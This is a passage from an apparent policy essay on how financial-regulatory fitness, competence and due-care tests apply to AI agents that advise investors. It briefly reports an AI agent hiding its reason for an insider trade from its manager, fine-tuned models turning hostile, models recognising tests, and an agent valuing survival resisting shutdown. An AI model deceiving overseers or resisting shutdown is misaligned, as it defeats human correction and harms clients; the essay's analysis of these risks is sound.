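| References from earlier employers | What people who saw the work thought of it | Reports from other firms, and the supplier's history of faults |
| Unpaid debts and bankruptcy | Whether the person meets obligations | None |
| Training, experience and available time | Whether the person can do the job | Test results and computing capacity |

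The equivalents for a machine are weaker than they look. Neither a conviction nor a breach of the FCA's own rules automatically disqualifies a person. The FCA's *FIT 1.3 Assessing fitness and propriety* lists factors for judging a breach, including how recent it was, whether the individual knew they were breaking the rules, what training they have had since, and their "remorse and insight". An engineer could say when an agent's fault occurred and whether the supplier has fixed it. But remorse has no equivalent in an agent, even if the agent can produce a fluent apology.

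The volume of an agent's work also makes its record hard to judge. FIT is a list of events in one person's life, and a human adviser with 40 serious breaches would probably never work in finance again. A model with 40 serious breaches in a million recommendations across 200 firms would have failed once in every 25,000, which may be better than the average adviser. The brokerage would need to judge the agent by its failure rate, and the FCA's criteria don't set an acceptable one.

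Debt is the one item on which an agent's record would be clean but of no use to the assessor. The FCA says that limited means do not in themselves make a person unsuitable, so the assessor mainly looks for unpaid court judgments and bankruptcies, which may suggest that someone is unreliable or desperate enough to steal from clients. An agent would have neither on its record because it has no creditors, and it would have nothing to spend stolen money on.

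### Candour and references

Candour often matters more than the original offence. The FCA (2025) banned Marta Kosciuk from all regulated work because she had a criminal conviction, failed to disclose it, and gave the regulator false information about it. In *Frensham v FCA* (2021), the Upper Tribunal considered a ban on an adviser whose offence involved no financial dishonesty and was unrelated to regulated work. According to the law firm Cohen & Gresser, the tribunal held that the conviction alone could not justify a ban, but upheld the ban because the adviser had not been open with the FCA.

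Regulators put weight on candour because they depend on people telling them what went wrong. An agent can hide its reasons even though it has no career to protect. In Apollo Research's simulation, a GPT-4 agent usually hid the real reason for its insider trade from its manager. An agent's honest answer can also be wrong. If the FCA asks a new copy of the model why it recommended a fund last March, the copy won't remember doing so and can only read the log and offer a plausible reason.

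References work better in principle. A UK firm hiring someone for a certified or senior role must generally request references from the person's employers over the past six years, and those employers must correct a reference if they later discover misconduct. According to Linklaters, rules that took effect this year mean an employer should also consider mentioning an investigation that the person's departure cut short. When a registered employee leaves an American brokerage, the brokerage must file a form with FINRA within 30 days giving the reason.

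Nobody has to give the brokerage a reference for an agent. If a rival stopped using the same model because it kept misreading clients' ages, the brokerage might never hear about it. The supplier probably knows, since it sees complaints from all its customers, and it is the closest equivalent to a previous employer. But it is also trying to sell the agent to the brokerage, so it has a reason not to mention the problem.

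### What a blank record means in the EU and the US

The brokerage's agent could easily have no record, because the supplier released the model last week. Whether that disqualifies it depends on who has the burden of proof. In the UK, a regulator may approve a senior manager only if it is satisfied that the person is fit and proper, and a firm must be equally satisfied before it certifies anyone, so a candidate nobody knows anything about should fail.

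The EU's banking and markets authorities publish joint guidelines on the suitability of directors and "key function holders", such as heads of risk and compliance. Zetzsche and colleagues summarise the requirements as good repute, honesty, integrity, independence, knowledge, skills and experience, plus enough time for the job in the case of directors. Under the 2021 version, a person is presumed to be of good repute unless there are objective grounds to doubt it. If the same presumption applied to an AI agent, a model nobody had used would be presumed to be of good repute merely because it had no track record.

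The independence requirement is more demanding. Under the guidelines, directors should have the courage to challenge their colleagues and resist "group-think". An agent designed to do this might do it well, since it does not fear the other directors. But if those directors use the same model to prepare for meetings, the agent may only repeat advice they have already had.

The US test is narrower and more mechanical, with no general assessment of character. Under the Securities Exchange Act, events such as any felony conviction in the past ten years or an SEC bar bring "statutory disqualification" from working at a brokerage, though a firm can ask FINRA to let it employ a disqualified person anyway. The rule applies to persons, so nothing an AI agent does can disqualify it. Read literally, the UK test would reject the untried agent, the EU test would presume it to be of good repute, and the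 US test would not apply to it.

### Bullying, social media and private life

Since 1 September 2026, serious bullying, harassment or violence towards a colleague can breach the FCA's conduct rules at any firm under the senior managers and certification rules. Coverage outside banks was previously less consistent. The FCA also published guidance on how such behaviour affects fitness. According to its *Tackling non‑financial misconduct in financial services* (2025), 95% of the 79 respondents to its consultation wanted the guidance, and the FCA hopes it will stop people from escaping their record of misconduct by changing jobs.

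Conduct in private life can count too. The FCA treats private dishonesty as always relevant, and violence as relevant if it suggests a risk to customers or colleagues. Threats on social media may count, but lawful opinions that upset colleagues generally do not. There must be a material risk that the person will break the rules at work, not a "remote or speculative" one. Firms don't have to monitor their staff's private lives, and only need to investigate if they have good reason, such as a plausible and serious allegation.

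An AI agent has no private life in which to misbehave. If it sent abusive messages to a junior analyst at work, only the people who let it do so could have broken the conduct rules. Those rules bind employees, a term the FCA defines, following the statute, as including a person who "personally provides" services under the firm's supervision or control.

For an AI model, the closest equivalent to a person's private life is what it does outside finance. The model behind the brokerage's agent may also tutor schoolchildren, write software and answer medical questions. If it lied to an online shop's customers, the brokerage would have reason to worry that it might lie to investors too.

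Some evidence suggests that bad behaviour carries over between such different jobs. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of computer code with undisclosed security flaws. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, the retrained model gave harmful or hostile answers, such as that AI should enslave humans, about a fifth of the time. The original model gave none. The effect disappeared when the examples made clear that the user wanted flawed code for a class on security. These models may therefore have something like character, and the FCA's interest in conduct outside work may make as much sense for an agent as for a human adviser.

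Another reason the FCA looks at private life is that some conduct is so serious that letting the person work in finance could undermine public confidence, even if they are unlikely to repeat it. A regulator could apply the same reasoning to a model notorious for helping fraudsters. Customers might reasonably object to a bank using it, however well it behaved there.

### Copies, retraining and replacement

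According to the FCA, one purpose of vetting staff is to make sure the firm itself meets regulatory requirements. Checking past conduct helps with this if character persists, so that someone who cheated one employer is more likely to cheat the next. The threat of exclusion also gives all staff, honest or not, a reason to behave.

Copying an agent makes its behaviour easier to predict, because one copy's record is evidence about every other copy with the same instructions and tools. The brokerage can also test the agent on thousands of invented clients, which it couldn't do with a human adviser. The results would be less reliable if the model recognised the tests, or if real clients behaved differently from the invented ones.

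Retraining makes a model's conduct much harder to predict. The effect of Betley and Evans's 6,000 examples suggests that retraining can change a model's character faster than most people change theirs. The rules for human candidates assume more stability. In April the FCA (2026) extended the validity of a criminal records check from three months to six. A supplier that updates its model every week would release about 26 versions in that time, and the record earned by one version would become a weaker guide with each update.

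A supplier can also withdraw a model that has a bad record and sell a successor that has none. A banned adviser who changes their name is still the same person, and the FCA can usually find out. The successor model, however, might share most of the old one's training data and all of its faults, or it might be a real improvement. An assessor would therefore have to follow the supplier's record across models, much as the FCA considers whether a candidate has managed businesses that failed.

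### Bans, fines, censure and prison

The test works less well as a deterrent to an AI system than as a prediction of its conduct. Zetzsche and colleagues conclude that fines, lost pay and public shaming mean little to an AI system. They say the same of disqualification, which they compare to a death penalty, "unless the AI is programmed to have a desire to survive". Programming in that desire would be a bad idea, because an agent that valued its own survival would have a reason to hide its mistakes and resist being switched off. Being able to switch the agent off is one of the firm's most important safeguards.

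Removing a dangerous agent is still useful even if it doesn't punish the agent. The FCA can't do this with a prohibition order, its ordinary ban, because the statute allows one only against an individual. It could instead restrict the brokerage's permission to stop it using the agent. A ban on an individual can apply at every authorised firm, but this restriction would bind only one brokerage, and other firms could keep using the same model. The FCA could make a rule for all firms, but it would have to define the model precisely enough for the rule to be enforceable and broadly enough to cover a lightly retrained version with a new name.

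Public censure could influence a model's supplier, which could lose sales. The FCA generally can't discipline a supplier outside its perimeter, but it can publish what it finds when it investigates a firm. If an enforcement notice named the model and described how it had misled clients, other firms would probably hesitate to buy it. A published ban on a person similarly warns other employers.

Prison has no equivalent for software, and for humans it depends on proving an offence that an agent's presence may make impossible to prove.

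Zetzsche and colleagues would reconsider the whole approach. They suggest letting firms report and fix failures without blame, and encouraging them to share early warnings. Firms would face sanctions for breaking rules on whether and how they must be able to explain their systems. But a firm that never expects punishment may deploy agents before they are ready, so blame-free reporting seems safer for unexpected faults than for ones the firm could have found by testing.

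### An AI on the board

An agent that can't pass the test for an adviser might still be able to sit on a firm's board. Some countries let a legal entity hold an executive post, or have no rule on the matter. Zetzsche, Buckley and colleagues suggest that in those countries it may be lawful to put an AI on the board by creating a company whose only activity is to run the AI. They imagine it handling routine tasks, for instance on the board of a company that exists only to hold securitised loans. They would still want most of the board to be human, to keep the business going when something happened that the AI could not handle.

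In 2014 Deep Knowledge Ventures, an investment firm in Hong Kong, said it had given a seat on its board to VITAL, a program that analysed biotechnology companies. VITAL was never legally a director, but the human board members agreed to consult it before investing.

Most of these jurisdictions would not allow an AI director either. Delaware, Australia, Canada and Singapore all require directors to be natural persons, but the UK's Companies Act 2006 requires this of at least one director and has allowed companies to fill the other seats. Zetzsche and colleagues' method might therefore put an agent on a British board in substance, but the company running the agent would need a human director of its own. That person would have a legal duty to exercise independent judgement, and could not fulfil that duty by just passing on the agent's decisions.

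A regulated firm must also fill certain senior management posts, such as head of compliance, with people the regulator has approved. An AI agent cannot hold one of these posts, just as it cannot serve as a firm's nominated officer.

### Fewer people, further from the act

Although the law keeps AI agents out of senior posts, they can do junior jobs without the certification checks that employees need. The statute requires a firm to take reasonable care that no employee does a certified job without a certificate. An agent is not an employee, so the firm may give it the job without certifying anything.

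Suppose the brokerage used to employ 40 advisers and 10 traders and certified each of them every year. It replaces them with an agent, under one senior manager and two technicians who approve changes and set limits. The test now covers at most three people instead of 50, and none of the three has to speak to clients.

At firms that trade by algorithm, the FCA already has a certified role for people who approve a trading algorithm for use or have significant responsibility for monitoring it. A character test makes sense for this role because an honest person in it can refuse to release a program that misleads other traders. There is no equally specific role for approving an agent that advises retail clients.

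Finn and colleagues describe the danger as "accountability losing contact with execution". The firm can name a responsible manager but can't show what that manager knew about the agent's work or challenged in it. The manager may be honest and solvent, but those qualities protect clients only to the extent that the manager influences what the agent does.

### What the 2026 reforms would change

The UK government is cutting back the test for humans. HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026), published in April, does not mention AI, but it sets out the government's decision to remove certification from statute and let the regulators replace it with their own rules. The government and the regulators both aim to halve the regime's burden. Large firms had complained of making thousands of assessments a year, and several respondents thought the certificate had become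 a formality. A small minority said certification supports a culture of accountability below senior managers.

The same package would let firms appoint some senior managers after their own fitness check and only notify the regulator. Linklaters reports that the bill making these changes also removes the statutory requirements on statements of responsibilities. According to UK Parliament's *Financial Services and Markets Bill [HL]* (2026), the bill passed from the Lords to the Commons in September and was still there in late November.

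On 22 October the FCA and the PRA opened consultations on how they would use the new freedom. EconoTimes' *UK Regulators Propose Ending Certification for About 139,000 People* (2026) reports that those people perform about 261,000 certified functions, and that the FCA expects the proposals to save firms £229.9 million a year. According to the Bank of England's *Regulators unveil plans to simplify Senior Manager and Certification Regime* (2026), significantly fewer roles would face enhanced checks by regulators. Recamara's *FCA proposes scrapping Certification Regime in SM&CR overhaul* (2026) reports that the Lloyd's Market Association, which represents insurers in the Lloyd's market, wants the changes sooner. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *FCA Senior Manager Reforms Could Open Door To Bad Apples* worry more about whom firms might appoint without prior approval.

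The reform would probably leave fewer vetted people doing the work that can harm customers, because automation removes certified staff from that work and the reform removes the certificate from many of those who remain. This matters more than the narrower formal difference between humans and agents, neither of which would need a certificate. If regulators also stop approving some senior managers in advance, a firm could deploy an agent under a manager whom only the firm had checked.

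The reform could also make the problem easier to fix. HM Treasury expects the regulators to keep whatever rules they need on the suitability of individuals below senior managers, and the FCA can amend its rulebook without waiting for Parliament. It could require firms to vet anyone who approves a customer-facing agent, as it already does for people who approve trading algorithms. Firms told the Treasury that updating a statement of responsibilities for every temporary delegation was excessive. That may be right for holiday cover, but the FCA would want a record when a firm hands a team's work to an agent.

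Firms will also be able to apply for a senior manager to be approved with conditions or a time limit, without the stigma of a formal notice. The Treasury has interim appointments in mind. The FCA could use the same power when a manager takes charge of a new AI agent, approving the manager for a year on condition that humans review the agent's recommendations. It could then review the agent's performance when the approval expires.

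### Vetting the human, the agent or neither

Supervisors who think existing rules are enough would test the manager more carefully and leave the agent to the firm's controls. They would also need to change what counts as relevant experience. Zetzsche and colleagues note that EU authorities have expected executives to have at least three years' experience as executives. Requiring that experience to come from financial firms would exclude many people who learned to manage AI at technology companies. Finn and colleagues' standard for an accountable executive would be a useful supplement, because it tests knowledge that a manager of good character could lack. The executive should understand an agent's purpose, limits and warning signs well enough to challenge its use.

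People who would base liability on harm see less need for character checks, because the firm pays whether or not anyone was dishonest and so has a financial reason to do its own vetting. But compensation is a poor substitute for prevention when the firm can't afford the claims, or when an elderly client has spent her last years worrying about lost savings. Fit-and-proper tests exist partly because regulators prefer to keep dangerous people out before they cause harm.

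Supporters of licensing could build a real equivalent of the test from test results, incident rates and the supplier's record across models. Its most valuable part would probably be a duty to give references. Authorised firms that withdrew an agent for misconduct would have to tell the FCA which model they had used and what went wrong, so that the next firm could check before buying. This would require only a reporting rule for firms that the FCA already regulates, not a theory of machine character or a new legal person. Suppliers might object that a badly configured agent would damage the reputation of a good model, so the reports would have to describe the configuration too.

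Deterrence is a stronger argument than competence for reserving some acts for humans. An agent may give better advice than most advisers, but it has no livelihood for a client to threaten, and it wouldn't try to avoid a ban. Keeping a vetted adviser involved preserves the deterrent only if the adviser has the authority to refuse the agent's recommendation and enough time to consider it, unlike the analyst who had under ten seconds for each alert.

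## What does a certificate of competence show about an AI agent?

Competence seems easier for an AI agent to demonstrate than good character. Leading AI models can pass many of the exams that human advisers sit, but none has the kind of personal history that a fit-and-proper test examines. Most competence rules apply only to people, though, so an agent usually needs no certificate. Even if it earned one, the certificate might be little evidence of how it treats clients.

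### How advisers qualify

The EU rule is in Article 25 of MiFID II, the directive that governs investment firms. Under the text published by ESMA, the EU's markets regulator, a firm must ensure that "natural persons giving investment advice" have the necessary knowledge and competence, and must be able to demonstrate this to its national regulator. ESMA's *Guidelines for the assessment of knowledge and competence* (2017) define knowledge and competence as an appropriate qualification plus at least six months of full-time experience. Someone who lacks either can advise under supervision for up to four years. The supervisor takes responsibility for that advice as if it were their own, and signs the report explaining why it suits the client.

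British and American regulators combine exams, practice and further training in different proportions:

| | To start advising | To continue | If an agent advises alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, under MiFID II | A qualification and six months' experience, or supervision | A review at least once a year, and continuing training | No natural person gives advice, so the firm has nobody to assess |
| UK, under the FCA's training rules | Supervision, with up to four years to complete a qualification | 35 hours of training a year and an annual statement of professional standing | The rules cover employees, and the agent is not one |
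| US, under FINRA's rules | Usually two exams, with pass marks of 70 and 72 | Annual training | The exams are for people who work at the brokerage, so the agent takes none |

In all three systems, the requirement for a qualified adviser becomes impossible to breach when an AI agent gives the advice, but the firm's other duties still apply. Article 25 requires the firm itself to recommend suitable investments, and the FCA requires firms to employ people with the skills for their own jobs. So the brokerage must still give good advice, but it doesn't have to show that the agent giving it is qualified.

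### Finding a qualified person behind the program

Regulators have partly filled this gap by requiring competence from the people who build or oversee the program. Since 2017, FINRA has required people who are mainly responsible for designing an algorithmic trading strategy to register as securities traders and pass an exam. That rule doesn't cover people who build an agent to advise clients.

ESMA's *Guidelines on certain aspects of the MiFID II suitability requirements* cover automated advice. Staff who help define an advice tool should understand the "rationale, risks and rules" behind its algorithms and be able to review the advice it produces. ESMA has gone further in its guidelines for crypto-assets. When a crypto firm automates its advice, the competence criteria apply to the "staff responsible for determining the content" of that advice. These guidelines have applied since 28 July,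 and Luxembourg's financial regulator, the CSSF (2026), has adopted them.

Some firms objected that the engineers who design these systems know about algorithms rather than the risks of crypto-assets. In response, ESMA's *Final Report on Guidelines for Assessment of Knowledge and Competence under MiCA* (2025) clarified that the full criteria don't apply to staff who have no say over content. Staff who only set the parameters for delivering advice need to know enough to ensure that clients receive appropriate advice.

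This works well for older automated advisers, because somebody wrote down which answers lead to which portfolio. A language model composes its recommendation during the conversation. The brokerage's staff choose the model, write its instructions and decide which funds it may recommend, but none of them determines the content in the way ESMA seems to have in mind. A regulator would probably treat whoever writes the instructions as the person who determines the content. That person could know a lot about crypto-assets and still be unable to predict what the model will tell a particular client.

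The EU may also write its criteria for human advisers into a directive, which would make them harder to revise than ESMA's guidelines. A&O Shearman's *EC call for advice to ESMA requesting technical advice* reports that the Council and the European Parliament approved a package of amendments to MiFID II and other laws in June. The European Commission's 2023 proposal included an annex, *Minimum professional knowledge and competence requirements*, that would list in the directive what advisers must understand.

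### How Australia filled the gap

Australia had a more serious problem, because its law places the duty to act in a client's best interests on the provider of the advice. When a human advises, the provider is very likely that person and not their employer, according to *Unravelled considering robo advice* (2019) by the law firm Allens. Allens thinks the law was "clearly" drafted "with a human in mind". If no human gave the advice, one could argue that nobody owed the duty.

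Under section 961(6) of the Corporations Act, if no individual provides the advice, the duty falls on whoever offers it through a computer program, usually the firm. The people who built the program may have done most of the thinking, as Allens points out, but a developer that builds it for someone else is not the provider.

That settles who owes the duty, but not who must be competent. In Australia, anyone who gives retail clients personal investment advice generally needs a bachelor's degree, an exam pass and a professional year, and must then keep training and follow a code of ethics. The Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC) accepts in Regulatory Guide 255, *Providing digital financial product advice to retail clients* (2016), that none of these training and competence standards applies to an algorithm. ASIC relies instead on every licensed firm's duty to be competent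 as an organisation. To meet that duty, a firm giving digital advice must have at least one responsible manager who satisfies the standards for human advisers.

ASIC also expects the firm to have somebody who understands the technology and somebody who can review the advice. The firm should test the algorithm before launch and regularly afterwards, have a qualified person check a sample of its advice, and be able to suspend it if an error is likely to cost clients money.

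Paul Resnik, whose company sells risk-tolerance tests to advisers, called these standards "quite low" in Money Management's *ASIC robo guidance not adequate*. He noted that one person could both understand the algorithm and review the advice. That may be enough for a simple program. A questionnaire with ten questions and four answers to each has about a million combinations, and a computer can check the portfolio each one produces. An AI agent can't be checked exhaustively in this way, because nobody can list every conversation a client might have with it.

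Other parts of the guide also fit language models badly. ASIC expects a firm's staff to understand the rules behind an algorithm's advice, though not its code, but a language model's behaviour doesn't come from a set of rules that anyone can read. ASIC also wants firms to keep records describing seven years of changes, and suggests storing the different versions. A brokerage that rents its model can't store it, and may know only that the supplier released an update on a certain date. Astris Law's *Can AI give financial advice* reports that ASIC has publicly questioned whether current regulation of AI is sufficient.

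Under the Monetary Authority of Singapore's 2018 guidelines on digital advisory services, the board and senior management must oversee the algorithm, and the firm needs staff with the expertise to develop and review it. Singapore normally required companies managing retail investors' money to have a five-year record and S$1 billion under management. A digital adviser could get a licence without that record if its leaders had experience in both fund management and technology, it offered only simple products, and an independent auditor examined the business after its first year.

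The audit adds useful evidence about how the program has performed with real clients. A manager's qualification is less direct evidence. An adviser's exam tests whether someone can give good advice, which is different from noticing one bad recommendation among hundreds of good ones. In Dratsch's study, qualified and experienced radiologists missed many of the AI's mistakes.

### AI models on the exams

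A regulator could try to certify the agent directly by giving it the human exam. In *Reasoning Models Ace the CFA Exams* (2025), Patel and colleagues tested AI models on 980 questions from mock papers for the Chartered Financial Analyst (CFA) qualification, which investment analysts take in three levels. Gemini 3.0 Pro scored 97.6% at Level I, and GPT-5 scored 94.3% at Level II. Gemini 3.0 Pro scored 92.0% on the written answers at Level III.

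The CFA Institute doesn't publish its pass marks, so the researchers used thresholds of roughly 60% to 70% from earlier studies. Six of the models they tested passed all three levels. Fewer than half of the human candidates at recent Level I sittings passed, and the institute suggests about 300 hours of study for each level.

Models passed accountancy exams earlier. Eulerich and colleagues, in *Is It All Hype?* (2024), tested ChatGPT on four accounting and auditing qualifications, including the US certified public accountant exam. The GPT-3.5 version averaged 53% and failed them all. GPT-4 averaged 85% and passed every section, but only after the researchers gave it worked examples and let it use other tools.

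In *How Much Does ChatGPT Know about Finance?* (2025), Fairhurst and Greene tested several models on questions from American financial licensing exams, and GPT-4 did best. The models were weaker on questions about a particular client's circumstances, such as tax status and insurance cover, than on general questions about markets. All these models are now out of date, and current ones would presumably score higher.

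Some of these scores may be too high because the models were trained on the questions. Exam publishers keep real papers secret, but practice questions and explanations are widely available online, and companies train models on much of what is online. A model might then reproduce a memorized answer where a human candidate would have to work it out.

Researchers can check for leakage by writing new questions of the same kind and difficulty. Zhang and colleagues did this for school arithmetic in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024). Some models scored up to eight percentage points lower on the new questions, while the leading models showed little sign of having memorised the old ones. An eight-point drop would leave the best CFA scores far above the pass mark, so leakage probably doesn't explain why models pass. It could still affect a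 comparison between two models that both score in the nineties.

### What an employer learns from a pass

An exam is useful to an employer partly because passing it is evidence of qualities it doesn't test. Suppose half of all trainee advisers are attentive enough to notice when a client is confused. If 80% of the attentive trainees pass the exam and only 20% of the others do, then 80% of those who pass are attentive. This could happen even if no question mentions confused clients, because passing takes months of careful work, and people who work carefully are presumably more likely to listen carefully too.

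The same arithmetic gives a different result for AI. If every leading model passes the exam, whether or not it notices when clients are confused, the brokerage learns nothing about that skill from a pass.

There is some evidence that abilities are correlated in models too. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024), Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto compared many models on a range of standard tests and found that a single factor explained about 80% of the variation in their scores. A model that did well on one test usually did well on the others. But those tests all had answers a computer could check, and the comparison included many weak models, whereas a brokerage would be choosing among a few strong ones.

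For *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?* (2025), Takayanagi and colleagues had 64 participants discuss investments with AI advisers. The AI often matched a human adviser at finding out what people wanted, but it could struggle when their wishes conflicted. Participants also trusted an AI adviser with an outgoing personality more, even though it gave worse advice, so customer satisfaction scores would be a poor substitute for a competence exam.

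The other experiment, reported in *Clinical Knowledge in LLMs Does Not Translate to Human Interactions* (2025), was in medicine. Bean and colleagues gave 1,298 people in the UK descriptions of medical problems and asked them what might be wrong and what to do. When the models received the descriptions directly, they named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People who consulted the same models named one in fewer than 34.5% of cases, and did no better than a control group that didn't use the models. Users often left out important details, and sometimes didn't follow a correct suggestion. The models' scores on medical exam questions did not predict these failures.

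These were 2024 models, and newer ones may be much better at drawing out missing details. Still, the experiment shows how large the gap can be between knowing an answer and getting an ordinary person to act on it. An adviser's client is in much the same position as those users, because a client who doesn't realise that a debt matters won't mention it unless the agent asks.

### From exams to whole jobs

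AI agents' results on tests of longer pieces of work also differ from their exam results. The best known of these tests is the *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, 2025), which measures how often agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. When the index appeared in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3%.

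Agents' performance on these projects therefore improved more than sixteenfold in about a year. The CFA exam could hardly have measured this improvement, because the best model had already scored 97.6% at Level I by the end of 2025. An exam doesn't help in choosing between candidates when every serious one gets nearly full marks.

The 41.3% figure is only loosely relevant to advice, though, because many of the projects involve design, animation, architecture or video. An agent that fails to produce a usable animation may still be good at recommending funds. The *Finance Agent Benchmark* (2025), from the company Vals AI, tests finance specifically. It contains 537 tasks of the kind that banks give junior analysts, such as finding and comparing figures in company filings. The agent can search the web and the SEC's database.

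OpenAI's o3 had the highest score in the original paper, 46.8%. In a separate study, o4-mini, a smaller OpenAI model released on the same day, scored 79.1% on a mock CFA Level III exam, where the study put the pass mark at about 63%. So models of that generation could pass a mock version of the last CFA exam, while the best of them failed more than half of an analyst's research tasks. By February 2026 Anthropic had reported 60.7% on the benchmark for Claude Opus 4.6, and it has released stronger models since.

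This suggests that firms should test an agent on the job they intend to give it, though it doesn't prove that today's agents are incompetent. The CFA Institute takes a similar precaution with humans, who need 4,000 hours of relevant work experience as well as three exam passes before they can call themselves charterholders.

### A certificate for a model that changes every week

An AI model's abilities can change suddenly, while a human adviser's knowledge usually fades slowly. FINRA generally lets people leave the industry for up to two years before they must retake their exams.

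An update can remove a skill from an AI model. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), Chen, Zaharia and Zou asked two versions of GPT-4 whether numbers were prime. The March 2023 version was right 84% of the time and the June version 51%, about the same as guessing. The June version was also less likely to follow an instruction to reason step by step. Both versions were called GPT-4, so a certificate issued under that name in March would have been misleading by June.

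Like a licence, a certificate for an agent would therefore have to cover one exact configuration, and it would expire at the next change unless the firm repeated the tests. An agent can take a long exam every night, so retesting this often is feasible, though it would be absurd for a human.

The tests could begin with the skills regulators already look for in people. ESMA suggests monitoring whether advisers ask clients appropriate questions, explain risks, and compare products to find the most suitable one. It also describes clients whose answers conflict, such as those with little experience and an aggressive attitude to risk, and warns that people may overstate their knowledge to an automated system. The brokerage could write test clients with these problems and count how often the agent detects them. It could report each skill separately, so that a good score for explaining fees doesn't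 hide a bad one for spotting contradictions.

The brokerage would need to know how well human advisers do before it could set a pass mark. In 2017 the FCA reviewed 1,142 pieces of advice and judged 93.1% suitable and 4.3% unsuitable, with the rest unclear. Suppose the agent's current version gives unsuitable advice in 4% of test conversations. The brokerage would need about 1,900 conversations with each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 6% in the next one, at the usual 5% significance level. Software playing the clients could complete these conversations overnight, but qualified people would have to check that the marking was sound.

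Repeating a test every week risks exposing the test conversations to the supplier, which may then train the model on them, deliberately or not. The score would rise without any improvement in the advice. An independent body could keep a large stock of conversations secret and retire each one after use. That would also help small brokerages, which couldn't afford to write thousands of their own.

Simulated clients have limits too. Bean and colleagues found that simulated patients didn't predict how badly real people would do, so some testing has to continue after deployment. The brokerage could telephone 200 randomly chosen clients each month and ask what they had bought, why it suited them and how much they could lose. If the share who couldn't answer rose after an update, the firm would have a reason to go back to the earlier version. It could also ask clients of its remaining human advisers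 the same questions, which would show whether the agent was worse or the fund was hard to understand.

### What to do with a bad result

If the next update left the agent's exam score at 97% but raised its rate of unsuitable advice in testing from 4% to 6%, a regulator that relied on the exam would not notice the increase. The four main views differ on what should happen once the firm knows about it.

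A supervisor applying existing rules would examine the manager's conduct. If she saw the figure and released the update anyway, the FCA could much more easily show that she had not taken reasonable steps. If she had ordered only the exam, the FCA could argue that a reasonable manager would also have tested the agent's advice. Supervisors therefore don't need the agent to hold a certificate, but they need to say which tests they expect. ASIC's list is a better starting point than most.

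Under a licensing system, a regulator could set a maximum error rate of, say, 5% and block the update at every firm at once. A certificate for the agent would add most here, since one set of tests could protect the clients of hundreds of firms. The agent would have to keep requalifying, which is closer to Utah's staged supervision than to an adviser's diploma.

A strict liability rule, which would make the firm pay for harm regardless of fault, could leave the choice of tests to the firm, but somebody would still need to look for errors. If an extra 2% of clients received unsuitable advice and claimed compensation, the firm would have a good reason to reject the update. But a confused client may not know that the advice was unsuitable and so may not claim, which would weaken that reason.

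In the medical experiment, capable models did little for ordinary users, which gives some support for having a human give the advice. That support is weaker than it seems because no doctors took part for comparison. The FCA's figure of 4.3% doesn't settle the matter either, because its reviewers worked mainly from files, and an adviser who failed to notice that a client was confused would hardly have written it down.

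## What counts as due care when an AI agent advises or acts?

An agent that passes every test can still recommend the wrong fund. If the client loses money, a court or regulator has to decide whether somebody should have taken more care. Four standards do most of this work in the UK and the US, and each depends on a human in a different way:

| Standard | Who owes it | What it requires | Where it depends on a human |
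|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Anyone with a duty of care | The care of a competent member of the profession | Comparison with human colleagues |
| Regulation Best Interest (US) | Brokerages and the natural persons who work for them | Reasonable diligence, care and skill in making a recommendation | A belief that it suits this customer |
| Fiduciary duty (US) | Investment advisers | Care and loyalty throughout the relationship | An adviser with interests to put aside |
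| Consumer Duty (UK) | Authorised firms | Acting to deliver good outcomes for retail customers | Good faith |

### The careful adviser in each standard

In English law, a person is negligent if they owe someone a duty of care, fall below the required standard and cause foreseeable harm, as Browne Jacobson's *Why professionals who ignore AI risk a negligence claim* explains. Professionals are usually judged against the practice of their peers. Under the *Bolam* test, from a 1957 medical case, a doctor isn't negligent if a responsible body of doctors would have done the same. Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) reports that the test still applies when clinicians use AI.

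A different test applies to explaining risk. In *O'Hare v Coutts* (2016), the High Court held that an investment adviser must explain the risks a reasonable client would want to know about, whatever other advisers usually explain. This test is easier to apply to an AI agent than one based on other advisers' practice, because nobody has to decide which advisers count as the agent's peers.

Regulation Best Interest has governed American brokerages' recommendations to retail customers since 2020. It binds the brokerage and any "natural person who is an associated person" (eCFR, *Regulation best interest*), so when an AI agent makes the recommendation, only the firm owes the duty. The care obligation requires "reasonable diligence, care, and skill" to understand an investment's risks, rewards and costs (Code of Federal Regulations, 2022). The firm must also have a reasonable basis to believe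 that the recommendation is in the particular customer's best interest.

The belief that a recommendation is right for a particular client is hard to find when a brokerage's agent reads the client's answers and recommends a fund by itself, because no human at the firm believes anything about that client. The firm can reply that it had good reason to trust the agent, and the SEC might well accept this, but believing that an agent is right for 98% of clients is different from believing that it is right for this one.

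Investment advisers, who give advice for a fee, owe a fiduciary duty, meaning they must put the client's interests first. The SEC's *Staff Bulletin* on care notes that this duty and Regulation Best Interest draw on the same principles. SEC staff also expect advisers and brokers to consider "reasonably available alternatives". A human might compare 20 funds, but an agent can compare every fund on the platform in seconds. If most firms used such agents, a regulator could reasonably expect more comparison than it does now.

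### What the SEC has told automated advisers

In 2017, SEC staff published guidance for robo-advisers, online services that build a portfolio from a questionnaire, often without human contact. The staff treated them as investment advisers with the same fiduciary duty as any other. The staff were mainly concerned that clients would have nobody to explain the disclosures, that questionnaires might miss important facts or contradictions, and that firms might not test and monitor their algorithms properly.

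The duties are the same today. According to Troutman's *AI Heightens Old Compliance Risks for Investment Advisers*, care still requires a reasonable understanding of the client's objectives and a reasonable investigation of the investments. Proskauer's *SEC Division of Investment Management Director Brian Daly Signals Innovation Forward Agenda* reports that Daly, who heads the SEC division responsible for advisers, said in December 2025 that he wanted to "enable, support, and regulate thoughtfully".

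Daly was more cautious about agents in January. Bloomberg Law's *SEC Official Says Investment Advisors Can Use AI for Proxy Votes* (2026) reports his view that AI models that can carry out their own recommendations shouldn't replace human judgment. His speech, *(Re)Empowering Fiduciaries in Proxy Voting* (2026), was about how advisers vote clients' shares, and he wasn't speaking for the Commission, so it is weak authority for a rule that a human must approve every trade.

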